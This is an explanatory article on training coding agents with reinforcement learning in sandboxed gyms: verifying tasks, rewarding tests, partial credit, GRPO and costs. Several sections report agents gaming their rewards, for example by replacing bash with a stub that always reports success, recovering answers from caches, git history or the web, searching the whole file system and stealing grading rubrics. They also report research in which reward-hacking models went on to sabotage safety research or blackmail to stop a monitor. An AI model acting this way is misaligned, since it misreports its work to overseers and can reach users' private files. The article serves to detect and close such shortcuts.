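Running the tests on the broken program and the original shows only that the verifier judges those two programs correctly. Reflection, which developed the Beam model, also looks for solutions that the verifier would misjudge. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a first review in which models check for leaked solutions, missing information and superficial tests. Reflection has unclear task statements rewritten where possible.

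In a second review, the models check whether an agent could work out every tested requirement from the statement and the visible code, whether the tests enforce the requested behaviour, and whether a trivial or incomplete solution could pass. They do not see the reference solution, because knowing it could make a vague statement seem clear. Three separate model calls check each point, and a single valid objection is enough to reject the task.

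This rule is strict. If each call had a 5% chance of flagging a sound task, and the errors were independent, the nine calls would reject 37% of sound tasks. Reflection could accept such losses because it began with several million tasks across all subjects and kept nearly one million.

Two agents then check the remaining tasks by running code. The first, called the ambiguity judge, looks for correct solutions that the tests would reject. It searches the repository for conventions that settle what the task statement leaves open. Where practical, it also writes an alternative solution and runs the tests on it. For `price_breakdown`, this solution could return the correct amounts under different names. If existing code used the names "base", "surcharge" and "express", the solver could have found them, and the strict test would be fair.

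The second agent, called the verifier-strength judge, looks for wrong solutions that would pass the tests. Before reading the hidden tests, it lists the requirements it finds in the statement and the code. It then checks whether breaking each requirement would make a test fail, and tries to write an incomplete solution that passes. For the parcel function, its list would include express delivery, which the two original tests miss, and its incomplete solution might be the flat surcharge. The judge may use only information available to the agent in training, so that it finds weaknesses that agent could encounter. CodeMidas's review of individual assertions serves the same purpose as the ambiguity judge.

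Some defects appear only during training. Reflection's developers look for nearly identical patches that received different grades, and have models examine tasks that no attempt has solved. A task may look hard because its tests reject correct solutions.

### Rewarding tests for catching planted faults

A builder can also measure a test suite's strength by planting faults in the program and counting how many the tests catch, as in mutation testing. Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) turned this measure into a training reward in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*. Their agent writes both a repair and a test for it. A harness then makes eight altered versions of the repair, some by fixed rules and some with a separate model. It adds the agent's other attempts at the task and keeps only the programs that fail hidden tests.

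The agent's test receives the score

V = k/n + b + h

Here k is the number of wrong programs, out of n, that the test catches, and b is a bonus of 0.5 for catching them all. h is −0.5 if the test accepts the agent's own repair when it is wrong, −0.25 if the test rejects a right repair, and 0 otherwise. A program counts as caught only if an assertion fails, because otherwise a test that crashed on every program would count as catching them all.

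Suppose the agent repairs the parcel function correctly and the harness produces eight wrong versions of it. A test that checks only the price of a 12-kilogram parcel might catch four, for a score of 0.5. A test that also covers 11 kilograms, 20 kilograms and express delivery might catch all eight, for a score of 1.5. The agent also gets 3 points for a correct repair and up to 0.6 for good working habits, such as reproducing the bug first, so a correct repair always scores higher than a wrong one, however good the test is.

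In the full method, training also gives extra credit to each assertion that catches a fault. Assertions that catch the same fault share the credit. Mohsin and colleagues removed different parts of the reward and evaluated the results on 270 SWE-bench Verified tasks held out of training. In the table, precision is the share of correct repairs among those the agent's tests accepted.

| Training | Tasks solved in one attempt | Precision of the agent's tests |
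|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 35.2% | 26.8% |
| Reward for right repairs only | 39.6% | 28.5% |
| Added score for the test as a whole | 40.7% | 38.4% |
| Full method, with credit for assertions | 43.0% | 41.7% |
| Full method without planted faults | 38.1% | 29.5% |
| Full method with rule-based faults only | 40.4% | 35.0% |
| Full method, counting crashes as catches | 39.6% | 33.0% |

The agent trained with the full method solved nine more tasks than the agent rewarded only for correct repairs. Each score has a standard error of about three points, so this gain is uncertain. The evidence that the full method taught the agent to write better tests is stronger. On a fixed set of repairs, its tests rejected 87.4% of the wrong ones, compared with 78.0% for the other agent. They also accepted more of the correct ones (80.0% compared with 74.0%), so they were not simply stricter.

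One in five correct repairs still failed the tests. In a further experiment, penalising assertions that rejected correct alternatives raised the share accepted from 78% to 84%.

The agent writes these tests itself, and the method still needs reliable hidden tests to decide which repairs are right. A builder could score the hidden tests in a similar way, but should not rely on planted faults alone, because the trained agent's tests caught 91% of faults made by familiar rules but only 74% of wrong repairs that other models had written naturally.

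### All-or-nothing rewards and partial credit

The model learns nothing from a reward of 1 or 0 when every attempt at a hard task fails. The builder can instead reward the share of tests that each attempt passes, but for repair tasks must choose which tests to count. In SWE-Gym, only about 10 of 760 tests are fail-to-pass, so an agent that changed nothing would earn 98.7% if every test counted. Counting only the fail-to-pass tests avoids this, as long as breaking any pass-to-pass test forfeits the reward.

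*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared partial-credit and all-or-nothing rewards on contest problems, keeping the rest of the training the same. In the main experiment, partial credit sped up early learning but made little difference by the end. The model solved 40.9% of problems in one attempt with partial credit and 40.6% without it. A second model solved 44.2% with partial credit and 46.4% without it. With sixteen attempts per problem, models trained with the all-or-nothing reward scored about two percentage points higher in all four comparisons.

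The share of tests passed can be a poor measure of how close a program is to being right. In one problem, a program must compute the product of all the numbers in a grid except one, modulo 12,345. A program that multiplies everything and then divides passes 84% of the tests but runs out of time when the numbers get too large. Another uses a better method but fails every test because of a small mistake. With partial credit, the first program scores higher, although the second is easier to fix. Li and colleagues found this kind of conflict in 225 of 392 tasks where no attempt had passed every test.

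Other schemes try to make partial credit more informative. *Beyond Binary* (2026) weights tests by difficulty. *RefineRL* (2026) squares the share of tests passed before the first failure, so a program that first fails halfway through the tests earns 0.25 instead of 0.5. Li and colleagues tried weighting tests by difficulty, and also tried switching from partial credit to all-or-nothing rewards a third of the way through training. Neither clearly beat all-or-nothing rewards for the whole of training.

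A small reward for an easy step can also train the model to do that step instead of the task. *Agnostics* (2025) gave a model a reward of 0.2 for any program that ran without an error but produced a wrong answer. The model learned to write programs that printed a fixed text such as "0", whatever the problem was.

All of this evidence comes from short programs. Partial credit may work better for whole projects, where the tests often cover separate features and few attempts pass every test. For repairs, all-or-nothing credit is the better default, with tasks chosen so that the model sometimes succeeds.

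### Prose or tests as the task statement

A task statement can describe the required behaviour in prose or consist of tests that the agent can read and run. Tests are more precise. An agent that could see the strict breakdown test would know which three names to use and could check its work before submitting it. However, it would get little practice working out requirements from a description, and it might satisfy only the examples in front of it, as happened with the flat surcharge.

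The builder can describe the tariff in prose, show the agent the 12-kilogram test, and base the reward on hidden tests that use other weights. RLEF used a similar division between public and private tests.

Prose can also vary in detail. Reflection's task generator has a setting for this, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* shows two versions of a task about merging two branches (parallel versions) of a project. In the short version, the agent must preserve both sets of changes and leave the existing tests passing. The long version also forbids installing packages and requires the project's tests to cover the features from both branches.

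A short statement gives the agent practice at inferring what someone wants, but it also limits what the hidden tests can fairly check. If the hidden tests required the agent to write new tests for both features, they would reject a reasonable solution from an agent that saw only the short statement. A builder who shortens a statement therefore has to remove checks for any requirement the agent can no longer infer from the statement or the code.

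## Closing off rewards earned without doing the work

Better tests can catch a flat surcharge, but they can't show whether the agent worked out a correct line or copied it. Copying is a risk in gyms made from working programs because the correct code existed before the task did. When a developer changes `weight - 10` to `weight + 10`, the original line may survive in the project's version history, in a compiled copy of the file, or in another copy of the package on the machine. An agent that finds the original line can pass every test without diagnosing the bug.

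An agent can also earn an undeserved reward by interfering with the scoring. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this grader gaming, and calls cases where a model gets hold of the answer solution contamination. Grader gaming can happen in any gym with automatic scoring, but solution contamination is a particular problem in gyms built from existing code.

### Where the answer survives

Git, the usual version-control software, keeps every saved state of a project, and some of those states can reveal the answer to a task. If the task comes from an old bug, the fix is in the later history. Removing the later commits does not help when the builder planted a fault or deleted a feature, because the answer is then in the earlier history.

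*Avalon-M1* (2026) reports both problems in public collections. SWE-Gym and OpenSWE contained each project's full history, including the human fix. SWE-smith added its faults to projects whose history still held the correct code, so one ordinary Git command could undo them. Deleting the branch that contains an answer isn't enough, because Git keeps the underlying data until a separate clean-up removes it, as *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) explains.

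| Leak | How it gives away the answer or the reward | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Version history | It holds the later fix, or the code from before the builder's edit | Remove later commits; for planted faults and deleted features, start a new history from the altered program |
| Caches, logs and compiled files | Building or testing the original program leaves traces of its code | Delete them before the agent starts |
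| Installed or duplicate copies | The same project may exist as an installed package or in a second source folder | Search the whole image, not only the project folder |
| Network access | A newer release or the published fix is a download away | Install dependencies in advance and block the network |
| Editable tests and scoring files | The agent can change a test, the program that runs it, or the file that records the reward | Add the tests after the agent finishes, and run them in a fresh sandbox |
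| Feedback and error messages | They may contain expected outputs or details of hidden tests | Return only the result and the score |

Solution leaks are common. *Avalon-M1* reports 60 environments that returned some form of the reference solution or answer to the model, often in feedback or error messages. In *Maco-RL* (2026), one model copied missing code from a build folder, and another attempt took the code from a parallel source folder and then repaired the imports.

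An agent can earn a false passing score even when it cannot change the test files. Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, describe a gym with many tests that the agent could not overwrite. The agent instead replaced `bash`, the program that ran the commands, with a dummy that always reported success. The protocol in *One to More, More to One* (2026) prevents this by copying only the agent's source changes into a fresh sandbox and running the tests there. Deleting everything that might contain a clue may break the program, so the protocol keeps the version tags from before the task's starting point, which some projects need in order to build.

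### Composer 2.5 and the SWE-bench loophole

While training Composer 2.5, Cursor found two leaks that a routine clean-up could easily miss. In one task, a Python type checker had left a cache behind. The model worked out the cache's format and recovered a deleted function's signature, which lists the inputs the function accepts. In another task, the model decompiled Java bytecode into readable code to reconstruct the interface of a third-party library.

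An agent that recovered the signature of `shipping_cost` would know that the function takes a weight and a delivery option, but would still have to write the calculation. Programmers also decompile libraries in ordinary work when the documentation is poor. Whether either is a shortcut depends on what the exercise should teach. Cursor treated both as reward hacking. It found them with monitoring agents, but gives no figures for how often they occurred.

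A simpler leak affected SWE-bench. In 2025, users reported that agents could read a project's later commits, including the human fix, inside the benchmark's own images. NIST points out that outsiders could check the effect on the leaderboard because records of past attempts were public. According to Jain's analysis for Cursor, *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, SWE-bench's maintainers then removed the later commits.

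Agents can also find the published fix online. NIST searched for this in attempts at 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and found that OpenAI's o3 had used newer code in two of them, while the other models tested had not done so. Jain later had a model audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, in which the agent had network access and the images still contained later history. The auditing model classified 63% of the successful attempts as having retrieved the fix. Most retrievals were from the web, but in 9% of attempts the agent had searched the version history.

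With the history removed and the network restricted, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. The newer model had retrieved fixes for about 55% of all tasks but lost only 14 points, so it could apparently have solved around three quarters of those tasks without the fixes. With a leak like this in a training gym, a model would miss useful practice by retrieving fixes for tasks it could have solved itself.

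### How training spreads a shortcut

Suppose a model solves a hard task in 20% of its attempts, but one attempt in a group of eight finds and submits a leftover copy of the answer, which always passes. The group's average reward is (1 + 7 × 0.2) / 8 = 0.3. GRPO scores the copying attempt 0.7 above the average and the other attempts 0.1 below it on average. Training therefore makes copying more likely and the ordinary approach less likely.

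On an easy task with a 95% solve rate, the copying attempt would be only 0.04 above the average. The incentive to copy is strongest on hard tasks, which could also teach the model the most.

A model can learn reward hacking by imitation, so *IQuest-Q1* (2026) excludes confirmed cases from all training data, including the rollouts used for imitation learning.

### Looking for leaks before and during training

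The usual check of a new task does not reveal leaks, because the altered program fails and the original passes whether or not the agent can find a copy of the original. Builders can instead ask an agent to attack the gym. CodeMidas uses such attacks to reject tasks, while Xiaomi's report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes using them to repair gyms. A "hack agent" received examples of earlier shortcuts, checked for them, and searched for new ones. It found many that the team had not seen in training and that the existing clean-up had missed. The team repeatedly closed these shortcuts and reran the agent until it found no working exploit in any gym.

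This procedure can only find what the hack agent can find. According to *Avalon-M1*, the missing code was still on the main branch in 519 of 2,698 MiMo coding tasks. This shows that even a careful developer's collection needs checking, though it doesn't prove that the hack agent overlooked the leftover code, because these tasks may differ from the ones Xiaomi used in its own training.

Once training starts, a sudden jump in the solve rate can point to a leak. If one group of tasks goes from 10% to 90% within a few steps while similar tasks barely change, the builder should read the newly successful attempts. In the runs where Jose and Stastny (2026, *Shallow Beliefs*) saw a model learn to exploit faulty tests, the model was doing so in nearly every attempt by the end of just 24 training steps.

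An unusually short attempt is another warning sign. An agent that reads two files and then submits 140 correct lines may have copied them from somewhere. *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026) describes agents that went to the commit containing the answer and produced correct code after almost no exploration. However, a model that knows the project well may also finish quickly, and a shortcut such as decompiling a library can take longer than an honest repair. The builder can use these signs to choose which rollouts to check, but a person or another model still has to read them.

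*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, measures how often agents pass when they look for existing solutions. The team had already removed later commits and blocked the network wherever a task did not need it. After these changes, attempts that searched the version history passed 56.6% of the time, compared with 60.0% overall. But 4.3% of attempts still retrieved some form of the solution, and these passed 72.3% of the time.

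The team therefore added a monitor that examines each attempt's commands, network use and edits, and penalises suspicious steps. A reviewing agent regularly reads recent attempts to find new kinds of shortcut, and the team adds recurring ones to the monitor's list. The table shows average results on three versions of SWE-bench.

| Result | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
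| Passed without a flagged shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a flagged shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

Anyone comparing only overall pass rates would choose the model trained without the monitor, even though it passed far fewer tasks without a flagged shortcut. Late in training, its passes without shortcuts dropped sharply while its overall pass rate could stay high, so the overall rate may not jump when the model starts relying more on shortcuts.

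The same monitor shaped the training and measured the result, so some of the improvement could come from shortcuts that the monitor doesn't recognise. An independent audit would give stronger evidence. Xiaomi's figures have a similar weakness. Its grader gave a reward of zero to confirmed cases of hacking, which stayed below 2% of attempts throughout training, but that share leaves out any cases the grader missed.

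### Effects beyond programming

A model that learns to cheat on coding tasks may also behave worse elsewhere. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025 by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, gives evidence of this. The researchers told models about ways to cheat, either in the prompt or through invented documents added to earlier training. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning in coding environments from Anthropic's production training, where those methods worked. One method was to end the test program early with an exit code that means success.

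The researchers then tested the models on unrelated tasks. According to Jose and Stastny's summary, the models cooperated with malicious people, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. Researchers call this emergent misalignment because the training never rewarded such behaviour directly.

Inoculation prompting, which presents cheating as acceptable in the training prompt, largely prevented the models from becoming misaligned more broadly, although they still learned to cheat. One explanation is that models learn from ordinary text to associate cheating with bad character, so practising forbidden cheating strengthens other bad behaviour too. Permitted cheating would not have this effect because it does not imply bad character.

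Jose and Stastny reproduced both results with Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests and hints about how to get past them. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned, for instance in a scenario where they could use blackmail to stop a monitoring system. When the prompt permitted cheating, misalignment scores were close to those of models that had never learned to cheat.

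The researchers also tried giving permission in advance, by training the model on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then described cheating approvingly, but after reinforcement learning it was more misaligned than cheating models trained without the documents. Its runs scored 0.37 to 0.55 for misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for those models. This suggests that a model's stated opinion of a shortcut does not reliably predict what it will learn from using one.

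Other replications found weaker effects. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained four open models at the UK AI Security Institute. The models often learned to cheat, but only some became more broadly misaligned, and only on some tests. One 7-billion-parameter model framed an innocent colleague in 65% of trials but gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of questions in a standard test. Giving the models permission to cheat had no clear benefit, though the group ran each version of the prompt only once.

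Yudelson and Ivanov found essentially no broader misalignment in Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, which discovered the shortcuts during training without documents or hints. Both models also cheated more often on unfamiliar coding tasks, but they scored close to zero on Anthropic's six misalignment tests, except for one that Kimi sometimes failed even before training. Telling GPT-OSS in strong terms that cheating was forbidden neither stopped it from cheating nor made it misaligned.

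The two models can become broadly misaligned, as they did when fine-tuned on insecure code. Yudelson and Ivanov suspect that their models learned tricks rather than a new character, and that documents about reward hacking may lead a model to associate reward hacking with a malicious personality. They also acknowledge that their training may have been too weak to cause broad misalignment.

It is hard to say which result a typical gym would produce. Anthropic used real production environments, but Yudelson and Ivanov's method is closer to normal practice in another way, because builders do not usually describe the shortcuts to the model. Most of the shortcuts in these experiments also interfered with the tests. None of the experiments isolates the effect of finding leftover code, which a model might associate less strongly with bad character.

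Telling a model it may cheat cannot replace cleaning, because the model still gets its reward without doing the work. In Golechha and colleagues' experiment, models learned to cheat fastest when the prompt encouraged it. Jose adds in *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* that more complex kinds of bad behaviour may require more detailed prompts.

### Is better cleaning enough?

Thorough cleaning keeps an agent from copying the answer, and Gui tested how models behave when there is none left to find. The sandbox had no network access and no later history, and the agent could read files but not change them. Eight models and a Claude baseline made three attempts at each of 20 tasks from Linux, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM.

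Nearly every model still searched for the answer, mostly on the harder tasks. When they found nothing in the version history, some searched the whole file system. In a sealed gym this earns no reward, but on a programmer's own computer the same search could reach private files and passwords. Gui counts even a look through system folders as serious, so the results may include some harmless exploration.

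Claude Opus 4.8 made no such attempts, although Jain had found that the same model retrieved fixes in most of its successful runs. Jain's agents had web access and ran in a different harness. Jain also notes that the number of attempts depends on the prompt; for example, telling agents to keep working without stopping increased it.

Gui believes the models learned to search while training in gyms that leaked answers. This is plausible, but Gui did not compare models trained in leaky gyms with models trained in clean ones. A model might also search widely because training rewarded persistence in general. The test did not include GPT or Qwen models.

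Stronger agents also find leaks that a gym's builders did not anticipate, as Composer 2.5 did with the type-checking cache. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes agents that tried other commands after the Qwen team blocked certain actions on GitHub. Agents may look for the scoring method as well as the answer. MIRI cites a finding by METR, an independent evaluator, that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack the reward in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of MirrorCode, using various methods to steal the grading rubric from the testing software.

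Cleaning is still worthwhile because it removes the easiest unearned rewards and leaves the monitor fewer cases to catch. But a builder has to repeat it as the model improves, and withhold reward from shortcuts found during training.

Even in a clean sandbox, a model may remember the fix from its training. In one of Gui's tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash recalled that FFmpeg's developers had already fixed the bug. It tried to download their code, failed, and then worked out a repair from the files it had. If it had remembered the fix itself, it could have entered that code without leaving any suspicious command in the record. The original code of a popular open-source program is probably in the model's pretraining data, so a planted bug may test recall as much as repair. Private code that the model has never seen avoids this problem and has no published fix to find.

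## Training the agent on test results

Once the tasks are clean and the tests are sound, the developer can start training. The model attempts a batch of tasks, the verifier scores the attempts, and the developer uses the scores to update the model before the next batch. The model must already succeed occasionally, because training can only reinforce actions that the model takes.

In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained an open model with a trillion parameters on 1,700 tasks written by experts. At each step, the model made eight attempts at each of 16 tasks, and they updated it twice using these 128 attempts. The run took 108 steps on 64 GPUs (the processors that run and train models), which was enough to go through the set of tasks about once. The model's score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 60.1% to 64.8%.

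### One group of eight attempts

GRPO turns the rewards of a group into an advantage for each attempt, which is positive if the attempt did better than average:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If the agent makes eight attempts at the parcel task with the wrong sign and two pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each passing attempt gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failing one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. If only one attempt had passed, it would get +2.65 and the others −0.38, so a rare success has a larger effect.

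Every token that the model wrote in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage. Test output and other text from the sandbox get no advantage, because the model didn't write them. The update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one.

To keep one batch from changing the model too much, GRPO limits how far each probability can profitably move. Let ρ be a token's new probability divided by its probability when the model made the attempt, and A its advantage. Training maximises the average of

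min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where clip keeps ρ between the two limits and ε is often 0.2. If the model wrote the correct minus sign with a probability of 0.30, there is nothing to gain from raising it above 0.36 until the next batch.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) leaves out the division by the standard deviation. Suppose all eight attempts pass, but a small length penalty gives four of them a reward of 1.00 and the other four 0.99. The standard deviation is 0.005, so dividing by it gives advantages of +1 and −1, the same as if four attempts had passed and four had failed. Without the division, the advantages are +0.005 and −0.005, which is closer to how much the difference matters.

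### Choosing tasks by solve rate

When all eight attempts at a task pass or all eight fail, every attempt has an advantage of zero. For a task with solve rate q, this happens with probability q⁸ + (1 − q)⁸. The table shows how this affects the amount of practice needed.

| Solve rate | Groups of eight with mixed results | Attempts needed per mixed group |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 104 |
| 5% | 34% | 24 |
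| 10% | 57% | 14 |
| 25% | 90% | 9 |
| 50% | 99% | 8 |
| 90% | 57% | 14 |
| 95% | 34% | 24 |

Few tasks in an ordinary collection fall in the useful range. In *LEGO-RL*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had a model attempt each task in a large pool four times. The model failed every attempt on 72.7% of the tasks and succeeded every time on 13.4%. They kept 2,699 tasks that it had solved one, two or three times. In a comparison with 951 tasks per run, a model trained on the screened tasks improved to an average of 67.1% on the validation tasks, while one trained on a random sample of the unscreened pool finished with the same score it started with.

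Screening is imprecise, though. In the main run with the OpenHands harness, 44.7% of the groups were still uniform during the first pass through the screened tasks. A task that the model solves 5% of the time has a 19% chance of at least one success in four screening attempts, and then a 66% chance of failing all eight attempts in training. Screening also used a different model from the one being trained. By the third pass, the share of uniform groups had risen to 51.4%, mainly because the model now solved more of the tasks on every attempt.

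The solve rate also depends on the harness. In *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (2026), it ranged from 6.9% with Aider to 27.0% with OpenHands on the same 183 tasks. Every task had both successes and failures when the researchers pooled attempts from all the harnesses, but when they grouped attempts by harness, 55.1% of the attempts were in groups where every attempt had the same result. A builder should therefore screen tasks with the same model and harness they will use in training.

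As the model improves, its tasks become too easy and developers have to add harder ones. Beam's developers introduced a harder set of software tasks 83% of the way through their run. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the model's score on DeepSWE rose from 35% shortly before this to 41% at the end, though it had already been rising. Cursor used harder tasks more often late in Composer 2's training, judging a task's difficulty by the number of turns and the amount of reasoning in attempts at it.

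Another option is to vary the number of attempts per task. *Orchard* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) generates attempts a few at a time and stops once it can form a group with a suitable mix of passes and failures. This saves attempts on tasks of medium difficulty but helps less with very hard ones, since a task with a 5% solve rate needs 20 attempts on average for its first success.

Partial credit can also make a group of attempts useful for training when all of them fail. Mehta and colleagues gave partial credit only for the target tests, which check the requested change, and gave no reward to an attempt that broke an existing test. Before training, most of their model's failed attempts at DeepSWE were near misses, and the median one passed 86% of the target tests. They did not train with an all-or-nothing reward for comparison, so the benefit of partial credit for this kind of task is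 still unmeasured.

Filtering discards every task that the model never solves. Some of these are sound tasks that only look impossible because of a strict memory limit or a website that the sandbox can't reach, and others are still too hard for the model.

### Imitation first, then reinforcement

In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) used imitation to prepare a weak model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, for reinforcement learning. The model initially solved 11.4% of SWE-bench Verified, and its main problem was following instructions. The harness accepted one command per turn in a fixed format, but the model often wrote two commands at once or failed to mark its command as a command.

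The researchers started with 21,336 Python tasks from SWE-rebench, each based on an old bug or other issue. They removed tasks that required guessing a name, involved changing more than seven files, had unclear descriptions, or gave inconsistent test results in 50 runs. This left 7,249 tasks. The model attempted each one ten times, with a worked example in its instructions, and 6,548 attempts (about 9%) passed.

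The group then trained the model to imitate these successes without the worked example, leaving out any turn with a badly formatted command. Its score rose to 20.5%. In one of the SWE-Gym experiments, imitating a model's own successes had lowered the score. It probably helped here because training on successful attempts could correct the model's biggest weakness.

The next stage was reinforcement learning with DAPO, a version of GRPO with four changes. DAPO drops groups of attempts that all earn the same reward, penalises long attempts, and gives every token equal weight, so longer attempts have more influence on the update. It also sets a looser limit on increases in probability than on decreases, which lets unlikely actions become common faster and helps keep the attempts varied.

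In the first stage of reinforcement learning, the model made ten attempts at each of 300 tasks per round. An attempt could last 40 turns and use 65,000 tokens of context. When progress slowed, the group doubled both limits. It also dropped tasks that the model had never solved or that had reached a solve rate of two thirds, leaving 2,028 tasks. The table shows the scores after each stage, including those on recent SWE-rebench tasks kept out of training.

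| After | SWE-bench Verified, one attempt | SWE-bench Verified, best of ten | Recent tasks, May 2025 | Recent tasks, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 11.4% | 31.0% | 14.5% | 14.6% |
| Imitation of its own successes | 20.5% | 43.0% | 22.5% | 21.0% |
| First stage of reinforcement | 35.7% | 54.6% | 36.5% | 31.2% |
| Second stage of reinforcement | 39.0% | 58.4% | 35.0% | 31.7% |

The first stage of reinforcement learning clearly worked, and it needed no stronger model as a teacher. The second stage had a less certain benefit. It made no clear difference on the recent tasks, and the researchers tested the final model with twice as much context as the earlier ones, which could account for part of the gain on SWE-bench Verified.

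The model also took more turns in the second stage, perhaps partly because the penalty for length was milder. In the first stage, the penalty grew from 0 at 10 turns to 1 at 40, so a passing attempt of 25 turns earned 0.5. In the second, the penalty reached 1 only at 80 turns, so the same attempt earned 0.79.

### One reward for hundreds of actions

Suppose the agent corrects the wrong sign in the parcel function but then breaks express delivery while tidying the code. A hidden test fails, so the reward is 0. If two attempts in its group pass, every action in this attempt gets an advantage of −0.58, including the correct repair.

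The verifier gives one reward at the end of an attempt, and training has to spread it over all the actions that led there. This is called the credit assignment problem. With enough attempts, the errors in assigning credit average out, because correct repairs are more common in attempts that pass. But long attempts contain many actions that had little effect on the result, and each adds noise.

Because a gym's sandbox can return to an earlier state, researchers can test a single action by replacing it with another. In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this at up to four points in each attempt. They choose points where the model was unsure what to do, and prefer file edits and shell commands to steps that only read a file. At each point, they restore the sandbox, have the model take a different action and continue to the end, and run the tests. The advantage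 of the original action is its final reward minus the reward of the alternative.

In the parcel example, the method might return to the moment before the agent tidied the code. If the agent submits its repair instead and passes, tidying gets 0 − 1 = −1. The method might also return to the repair and try a different edit. If that attempt fails too, the correct repair gets 0 − 0 = 0, so training no longer discourages the model from making it. Actions the method doesn't test get the reward minus the group's average, without division by the standard deviation.

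Each comparison is still noisy, since the alternative may succeed or fail because of something that happens later. Even so, after 24,000 ordinary attempts, a 14-billion-parameter model trained with this method solved 41.7% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 36.4% after the same number of attempts with GRPO. It also led by nearly five points on two other benchmarks.

The replays raised computing time from 188 to 321 GPU-hours, so Li and colleagues let GRPO run for as long as their own method. With 37,824 attempts, it reached only 36.7%. They also tried using the replays differently, training on an alternative whenever it did better than the original. In shorter runs with equal computing time, this scored 34.4%, against 36.2% for their method and 33.3% for GRPO. The comparison between actions therefore seems to matter more than the extra successes.

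The method's advantage over GRPO depends on replays taking little compute. When the researchers doubled the compute per replay in a shorter test, the method's score fell from 36.2% to 34.8%. At four times the compute, it was 33.2%, slightly below GRPO. The method also needs a sandbox that behaves the same way each time it is restored, so the researchers used only tasks whose tests gave identical results in three runs, and supplied recorded responses to tests that used the network.

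For Composer 2.5, Cursor corrected individual mistakes with short textual hints. Suppose the model tries to use a tool that doesn't exist, gets the error "Tool not found", and goes on to make hundreds of valid calls. The mistake hardly affects the final reward. Cursor therefore inserts a reminder of the available tools just before the mistake and recalculates the model's probabilities for its next action. With the hint, the probability of calling the missing tool might fall from 30% to 1%. Training then moves the model's probabilities without the hint towards those with it. This correction applies only to that turn, while the ordinary reward still applies to the whole attempt.

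During reinforcement learning, this method trains the model to imitate the choices it makes when given a hint. A person or another model must recognise the mistake and write a useful hint, which is easy when a tool is missing and much harder when the model has a wrong theory about a bug. Cursor used hints for many kinds of behaviour, from coding style to communication, but published no separate results for them. The evidence for replaying decisions is much stronger.

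Peng and colleagues looked for useful actions in failed attempts without replaying them. A teacher model read each of its own failed attempts, knowing the outcome, and estimated the chance of success at various points. The estimate typically rose while the agent explored the code and fell as it approached a bad submission. They then trained a student model to imitate only the parts where the estimate rose. This let them use 32,536 failed attempts that most developers would have discarded, though the method relies on the teacher's judgement of what helped.

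### What the attempts cost

The cost of a run depends mostly on the number and length of the attempts. The main run by Du and colleagues, for example, had three passes through 2,699 tasks, with eight attempts at each task per pass, for a total of 64,776 attempts. The average length of an attempt grew from about 43,500 to 90,900 tokens during training. The estimate here uses an assumed average of 67,000 tokens and an assumed price of $2.50 per million tokens, which is what Cursor charges for the output of Composer 2.5.

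- The tokens cost 64,776 × 67,000 × $2.50 / 1,000,000, or about $10,850. That is 17 cents per attempt.
- An attempt lasted about 920 seconds on average, so the sandboxes ran for about 16,550 hours. At 11 cents an hour, the on-demand price that Peng and colleagues calculated for their own system, this costs about $1,800.

The total is about $12,650, excluding the cost of the updates themselves. Roughly half of it is spent on uniform groups. The estimate also assumes that the server keeps the processed history of each attempt in memory. Reprocessing the whole history on each of about 65 turns would add about $70,000 at Cursor's input price of 50 cents per million tokens.

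Customer prices include a profit, and smaller models are cheaper to run. The GRPO run by Li and colleagues used 188 GPU-hours for 24,000 attempts, including the updates. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, the run cost $564, or just over 2 cents per attempt. Erdil and colleagues' estimate for leading models is much higher, at $7.50 per attempt, because they assumed much longer attempts and more expensive tokens.

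Slow attempts also waste time. In the Beam run, the median attempt took 12 minutes, but about one step in five included an attempt that lasted more than six hours. Large runs therefore keep starting new attempts and updating the model without waiting for slow attempts to finish, so an attempt may begin under one version of the model and end under a later one. The tokens in Beam's training batches came from versions five updates old on average. Du and colleagues estimate that a step took 1.0 hour this way, compared with 1.9 hours when every attempt had to finish first.

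### Signs of a failing run

When the solve rate stays flat or drops, the training software may be at fault. In one run by Du and colleagues, the validation score fell from 55.6% to 15.0%, but only 60 of 172 attempts had reached the tests because the sandboxes did not start properly. In another, all 1,024 attempts ended after a single turn because the software could not read the model's tool calls.

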